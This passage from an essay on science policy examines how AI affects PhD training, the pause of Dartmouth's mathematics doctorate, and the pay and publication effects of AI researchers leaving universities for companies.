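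There is much less evidence on postdoctoral hiring. Miller and Smith describe a laboratory that let postdoctoral scholars go after the National Science Foundation said it could not fund two grants, which again suggests that money was the cause. Outside universities, Ide cites five studies in which junior workers did worse than senior ones in the occupations most exposed to AI. Those studies cover the wider economy, so they suggest what could happen to research jobs but don't show what has happened. Hao and colleagues found fewer junior authors on AI papers, but that doesn't show what has happened to research jobs either.

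### Mathematics

The pressure is greatest in mathematics because AI agents can do most of what a thesis traditionally shows a student can do. In *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?*, Pagel (2026) used Wikipedia's list of unsolved problems to count the famous ones that had been solved. About three a year were solved from 2015 to 2025, none with AI, and 13 were solved in 2026, all with AI.

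A good thesis problem has to be worth solving and within a beginner's reach, and it has to stay open for several years. In 2024, mathematicians began a project to formalise Maryna Viazovska's proof about packing spheres in eight dimensions, and a student built a master's thesis on it. Mathematicians finished the verification in February 2026 with Gauss, an AI system from the company Math, Inc., according to The Stanford Daily's *‘Like space aliens landing’*. That was enough time for a master's thesis, but a doctoral student who started in 2024 would still have been years from finishing.

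In November, Dartmouth College said its doctoral programme in mathematics, which usually takes seven to nine students a year, would admit none for 2027–28. According to 封面新闻's *“感到震惊”，顶尖名校宣布暂停数学博士招生* (2026), a Chinese news report, the college's stated reason is a review of the department. A Dartmouth professor who asked not to be named pointed first to weaker federal support for theory and new priorities among the college's managers, and then to AI's challenge to traditional training. The professor estimated that each doctorate costs at least $500,000 over five years. On that figure, skipping one intake of eight would save about $800,000 in the first year, minus the cost of paying others to teach the students' classes.

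*It Is a Small Math Program* (D'Agostino, 2026) notes that the college is trying to cut $50 million from its spending. George Washington University also paused its mathematics doctorate this year to protect funding for existing students, and is offering funded places again for 2027. So budgets seem to be the main cause at both universities, while AI makes a small pure mathematics programme harder to defend.

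Students disagree about how serious a threat AI is. Tasmin Chu, a doctoral student at the California Institute of Technology, called LLMs "an existential threat to the mathematical community" in an essay that Coda Story quotes. Understanding AI interviewed more than twenty mathematicians, including some incoming graduate students, for *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*, and many were optimistic about their own work. Those interviews took place around the beginning of August, before the Navier–Stokes and Riemann proofs, so some may have changed their minds.

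Part of the disagreement is about what a doctorate is for. András Juhász complains in *Proofs and Prompts* that mathematicians often confuse fear for their jobs with the aim of research and the value of mathematics in education. Agents are a cheaper way to produce theorems than doctoral students, but they make a doctorate more useful if its purpose is to produce people who understand mathematics, because there is far more to understand. Marcel Goh, a doctoral student at McGill University whom D'Agostino quotes, says "It was never about the theorems." Harris (2026) says in *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI* that the discipline's primary goal is to expand human understanding.

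At a Royal Society meeting in October, Timothy Gowers asked what mathematicians should do if AI no longer needs them (Ball, 2026, *Will AI kill off the mathematician?*). The most practical answer so far is that people still need explanations and teachers. A Harvard report in September recommended that universities make learning to explain one's work, both to other mathematicians and to the public, a requirement for the doctorate. Dartmouth already trained its students to teach, so D'Agostino thinks it paused the wrong programme.

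### Choices for a department

The simplest way to protect training is to have students do some tasks without AI. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) models this as "frontier apprenticeship", in which juniors work unaided on some of the tasks AI can't yet do, which lowers the quality of current output. The size of the loss depends on when they do it. In the laboratory example, a student adds only 5 a year beyond AI in her first two years, so the laboratory would lose at most 10 if she spent both years entirely on unaided practice. In the third year, it would lose up to 108. Departments should therefore protect time for unaided practice in the early years, when students also need it most.

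Students don't have to give up AI altogether. *The Capability Transfer* cites an experiment with an AI tool that withheld solutions and made students show their own working. Their results more than doubled while they had the tool, and they did no worse without it afterwards.

Some assessment should also take place without AI. Wang suggests short oral explanations, live coding, records of how the work developed, and letters describing what the candidate can do independently. These take staff time, so a department could use them at one or two points, such as the end of the first year. Students could use AI the rest of the time, since they will need to work well both with and without it.

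Earlier independence has the largest potential benefit. If AI helps a student reach full productivity after one year instead of two, the laboratory's surplus in the example rises from 34 to 137. The student also gets an earlier chance at credit, which has been coming later for decades because researchers have more to learn before they can contribute (the "burden of knowledge"). But a student who directs AI agents before she understands the method may not notice their mistakes. A department could give her a small project of her own in the second year, with a supervisor who checks her reasoning as well as the result.

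Smaller intakes make sense where supervisors are overstretched or graduates can't find suitable work. But if the best laboratories make the largest cuts, the remaining students learn from weaker supervisors, as in Ide's model. A department that admits nobody this year will also have hardly any new graduates in that field five or six years from now, whatever happens to its budget.

New roles could employ some of the people whom routine work used to support. Fields with a backlog of untested hypotheses need people who can run experiments, and mathematics needs people who can check that a formal statement means what it should and explain why a proof works. The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems and mathematicians have mixed feelings* reports that Terence Tao expects mathematicians to keep deciding which results matter and how to present them. These jobs will attract good people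 only if they offer proper contracts and promotion, because the priority rule gives little credit for checking or explaining somebody else's result. AI may also learn to explain proofs well, so training a whole cohort for that one job would be risky.

Most departments should start with protected early tasks and one assessment without AI, because both require few resources and still make sense if AI improves faster than expected. They could then let students lead projects earlier as the assessments show who is ready.

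### Signs that the pipeline is failing

A department or funder could look for these signs each year:

- Students can't explain or repeat their own analysis without AI.
- Total student numbers hold up, but the strongest laboratories take fewer of them.
- Researchers lead their first paper later in their careers, as may have happened in structural biology after AlphaFold2.
- Nearly every applicant has a strong letter, and committees fall back on the name of the university.
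- More students leave in the first two years, or good applicants turn down offers and say that they expect no job afterwards.
- Postdoctoral researchers take a third or fourth short contract because nobody is hiring at the next level.
- Editors struggle to find anyone under forty who can check a result in the subfield.

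## Dividing scientists between universities and companies

The division of scientists between universities and companies affects how much knowledge becomes public and who learns to produce more of it. Universities publish most of what they find and train the people companies later hire. A department can train a newcomer well and then lose her to a company that pays several times as much. She may do better research there because the company has more computing power, but the company also decides which of her results other scientists see, and she will probably stop teaching.

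### Why companies can outbid universities

In 1991 the economists Kevin Murphy, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny argued that talented people choose occupations where they can apply their ability on the largest scale and keep much of what they produce. A slightly better algorithm can serve a billion customers, far more people than a slightly better lecture can reach. A company can charge for the algorithm, so it can pay a lot to hire the person who improves it. A university that publishes the same improvement earns almost nothing from it.

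A high salary shows what a researcher is worth to her employer, which may be more or less than she is worth to everyone else. Murphy, Shleifer and Vishny worried most about occupations that mainly move wealth from one person to another. AI research creates wealth, but some of what a company gains by hiring a star researcher comes from taking customers from a rival.

### Tracking AI researchers through Census records

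Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues (2026), in *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need*, linked publication records to US Census Bureau data on jobs and earnings for 42,000 people who published mainly on AI or neighbouring topics. The share of them working in industry rose from 48 per cent in 2001 to 68 per cent in 2019. Over roughly the same period, industry's share of AI papers rose only from 27 to 32 per cent.

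In 2001 the best-paid 1 per cent of these researchers in industry earned $595,000 a year, and their counterparts in universities earned $301,000. By 2021 the figures were $1.94 million and $392,000 (in 2015 dollars), a gap of about $1.5 million. The data stop before ChatGPT's release and leave out unexercised stock options, so the gap is probably wider now.

Few researchers are offered that much money, and most academics stay. About 3.4 per cent of academic AI researchers left for industry each year by the end of the period, up from 2.2 per cent around 2010. Among researchers under 40, the rate was 6.6 per cent in 2021. About 70 per cent of those who left were still in industry five years later.

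Akcigit and colleagues compared academics who joined companies with similar academics who moved to another university. Three years later, those who joined companies earned 63 per cent more than the comparison group. They published 64 per cent fewer papers a year and received more than six times as many patents.

Most academics patent nothing, so the rise in patents is smaller than it sounds. The chance of patenting at all in a given year rose by 6 percentage points. A patent restricts who can use an invention but also makes it public. Other scientists probably lose more from results that companies neither publish nor patent, which these data can't capture.

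### How a conference paper leads to a company job

*The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers* (Miserocchi, Noray and Wu, 2026) followed about 150,000 computer scientists through their online professional profiles. Of those who finished a doctorate in 2005, 26 per cent had a tenure-track job three years later and 5 per cent worked for one of six large technology firms (Alphabet, Meta, Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and IBM). For the 2020 graduates, the figures were 15 and 11 per cent.

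Miserocchi and colleagues then tested whether companies recruit people because of their publications. The machine-learning conference ICLR makes its rejected papers and referees' scores public, and luck plays a large part in its borderline decisions. The researchers studied people who first submitted between 2017 and 2020 and did not yet work for any of the six firms. They weighted the rejected authors so that, as a group, they resembled the accepted authors in referees' scores, education and job history.

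Acceptance raised the chance of moving to one of the six firms by 2 to 6 percentage points over the next one to three years. Among students and postdoctoral researchers, the effect reached 9.4 points by the third year. Accepted papers still had slightly higher average scores after weighting, so better work may explain a little of the effect.

Universities reward publication to find and keep good researchers, but companies also use publications to decide whom to hire. Academics do much of the refereeing, so they are partly screening candidates for the firms that outbid universities. Among students and postdoctoral researchers, having a paper accepted made men more likely to join large firms, while for women it raised the chance of a tenure-track job by about 7 percentage points in the first two years.

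Five years after joining one of the six firms, researchers were publishing 57 per cent fewer papers than those who had taken tenure-track jobs. Miserocchi and colleagues estimate from this that the public loses about 1,050 AI papers a year, and 1,978 in other areas of computer science.

### How much science loses

Those estimates assume that people who joined large firms would otherwise have published like people with tenure-track jobs. But there aren't enough of those jobs for all of them, and many would have gone to another company instead. Departments can also replace people who leave. Suppose a professor who wrote five papers a year moves to a company, where she still writes nearly two, and her replacement writes four. Together they publish more than she did alone. The loss is larger if the replacement would have published nearly as much elsewhere, or if the university freezes the post,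 as many are tempted to do while federal money is short.

Miserocchi and colleagues give two more reasons for caution. Researchers may write extra papers to attract an employer, which would make the fall in publications after they move look too steep. But the output of people who moved to the large firms was already growing faster than others' before the move, so they might have published even more had they stayed. Comparing them with other researchers can't establish what a particular person would have done.

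Paper counts also don't measure quality. After moving, researchers were about 10 percentage points less likely to publish anything that others cited within three years. They became more likely to write a highly cited AI paper, but less likely to write one in other areas. Companies have published some of the most useful results in AI, including Google's transformer, the design behind today's LLMs.

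Companies also have equipment that universities lack. 爱范儿's *AI加速了科学，也在掏空大学* (2026), a Chinese article, reports that university laboratories working alone built about 65 per cent of large machine-learning models in the early 2010s and under 10 per cent in the 2020s. A researcher who wants to study such models may achieve little by staying at a university.

A rough calculation shows how much more productive she would have to be for the public to gain from her move. Suppose, with invented values, that a professor's papers are worth 1 a year to society and her teaching 0.2. At a company she teaches nobody and publishes 64 per cent less, so her papers are worth 0.36. Her unpublished work must then make up the other 0.84. If an unpublished result is worth a share *c* of a published one, she has to produce

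0.36 + 0.84 / *c*

times as much research as before. If *c* is one half, that is about twice as much, and if it is one quarter, 3.7 times. Someone who trains large models might well double her output with a company's computers. It is harder to believe of a philosopher.

### Whether other fields are following

Until 2021, the financial incentive to join a company was much stronger in AI than in other fields. Akcigit and colleagues found that the gap between top salaries in industry and universities grew by 400 per cent for AI researchers and by 75 per cent for scientists overall. Compared with moving between universities, moving to a company raised earnings by 63 per cent for AI researchers and by 23 per cent for the average scientist.

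In 2026 AI companies hired prominent people from many other subjects. *Why tech companies are poaching top economists* (Tiku, 2026) reports that Jacob Tsimerman of the University of Toronto won a Fields Medal in July and announced minutes later that he was joining OpenAI's safety division. Since May, Google and Anthropic had also hired three economics professors from Stanford, Chicago and Virginia. The physicist Maissam Barkeshli joined Anthropic in July, according to *美国顶尖教授批量离校加入OpenAI、Anthropic等AI巨头* (张), a Chinese summary of reporting by The Information.

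These cases show that companies want such people, but not that whole fields are emptying, because newspapers report departures and leave out the hundreds of mathematicians who stay. The best available count, a rough tally by The Atlantic cited by 爱范儿, is of at least 80 current or former professors at four leading AI companies, whereas American colleges and universities employ several hundred thousand full-time academics. The tally also includes computer scientists, who have been leaving for years.

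Still, a small number of departures could matter more in mathematics than in AI. An AI researcher who joins a company usually keeps doing AI research, some of which gets published, whereas a mathematician may change subject altogether. *The Math Superstar Who's Terrified of AI* (Cohen, 2026) reports that Tsimerman had already shifted away from number theory because of AI and now wants to use mathematical methods to make AI safer. That may well be a better use of his talent, but number theory still loses a supervisor. A professional society could measure the trend by asking departments each year how many people left for companies, how many were on leave, and whether anyone replaced them.

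Biology has a different problem, because some of its best-known AI work began inside a company. In July 2026 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had dissolved the AlphaFold team. 凤凰网科技's *专注Gemini 谷歌解散AI系统AlphaFold团队* (2026), which summarises the report, says that most of the original authors had been reassigned over the past year to projects built around Google's Gemini model, to areas such as enzyme design and nuclear fusion, or to Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug discovery company. Nearly a quarter of the full-time DeepMind authors had left the company. John Jumper, who shared the Nobel Prize for AlphaFold2, went to Anthropic with two colleagues.

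Pushmeet Kohli, who leads DeepMind's science programme, said the company used to organise each project around one major scientific challenge. It now focuses on Gemini-based systems that help scientists do research and may eventually automate parts of it. In Scientific American's *DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team. Here’s why scientists aren’t alarmed*, John Moult, who co-founded the CASP contest, says the breakup will do little harm to structural biology because other people are carrying the work forward. The AlphaFold database and prediction server are still public, and DeepMind made AlphaFold3's weights available for academic research in 2024.

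According to Scientific American, Demis Hassabis's decision to release AlphaFold widely for free reportedly caused friction inside Google because it brought in little direct revenue. In August Google announced that Hassabis would step down as head of DeepMind to become Alphabet's chief scientist. A company can end a line of research whenever its priorities change, so outsiders can rely on the work only if they already have what they need to continue it.

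### Sharing people with companies

According to Fortune (2025), leading corporate laboratories before ChatGPT's release often let established academics keep a university post at least part-time so they could continue teaching. Joint appointments give students supervisors who know how frontier models work, and give companies access to the students. These appointments are most useful in fields where researchers need computing power that universities can't buy.

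Full-time leave is riskier. Ben Levinstein, a philosopher at the University of Illinois, decided not to return from leave at Anthropic, Leiter Reports announced in March 2026 (*Levinstein from Illinois/Urbana to Anthropic (!)*). Joey Gonzalez of the University of California, Berkeley, expects most of his colleagues on leave at AI companies to stay there, 张 reports. Suppose a department holds ten posts open for two years each, and seven of the ten people never come back. The department has lost fourteen years of supervision by holding posts for people who were leaving anyway. A department should limit leave to a fixed term, hire temporary staff at once, and advertise the post as soon as the term ends if the person has not returned.

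Joint roles can also create conflicts of interest. The Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs helped to secure the arts and sciences faculty's access to AI models including Anthropic's Claude. In October he joined the trust that can appoint a majority of Anthropic's board, less than three weeks after the dean announced that Stubbs was stepping down as the faculty's AI adviser (The Harvard Crimson, *Former Harvard AI Adviser Joins Anthropic Oversight Trust Weeks After Stepping Down*, 2026). He remains a professor and a member of the faculty's committee on generative AI. Colleagues can't easily judge from outside whether every decision was sound. Universities should publish such ties and keep people who have them out of purchasing decisions.

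If too many scientists had ties to companies, few independent experts would also remain. Frazier (2026), in *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs*, warns that society could lose the expertise to govern what the companies build. Joint appointments only partly solve this, because scientists are poorly placed to criticise a company that pays them.

### Pay, computers and the right to publish

It makes little sense for universities to match the highest offers, because the $1.5 million gap would fund about three complete doctorates every year, at the Dartmouth professor's estimate of $500,000 each. In *How Sky-High AI Pay Warps Science*, Sanders and Schneier (2026) argue against competing for individual stars. According to a summary on daily.dev, they want universities to spread pay more evenly and give tenure credit for open-source work, arguing that strong institutions consistently outperform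 individuals.

Smaller raises could work better for people at the start of their careers, who are the most likely to leave. A university can't match a company's salary for a new doctoral graduate, but it can offer her a permanent post before a second or third accepted paper brings more offers. It should also expect some people to leave however well it treats them, and budget for replacing them.

Computing support suits researchers whose main complaint is equipment. Gonzalez says it would be hard to give up a company's resources and go back to working with graduate students who have very little. A shared cluster or a generous allowance for using AI models won't match what OpenAI can spend on one problem, but it may be enough for work that companies neglect, such as testing the companies' own claims. If researchers with generous allowances leave universities at the same rate as everyone else,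 funders are paying for the wrong kind of support.

The right to publish may be the easiest term to win from a company. In 2004 the economist Scott Stern found that firms that let scientists publish tended to offer biology postdocs lower salaries than firms that didn't, so some researchers will accept lower pay to be able to publish. In a contract with a company, a university could allow a short, fixed delay for patent filing but refuse any veto over publishing the results. It could also require the company to deposit the code and data needed to repeat the work, and exempt doctoral theses from any secrecy clause.

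Companies will resist these terms when the results are commercially valuable, and a poor department has less power to insist on them than a rich one. Funders could help by requiring the same terms in every grant that involves a company. The terms are failing if papers from joint projects appear late, leave out the code, or stop appearing once the results become useful.
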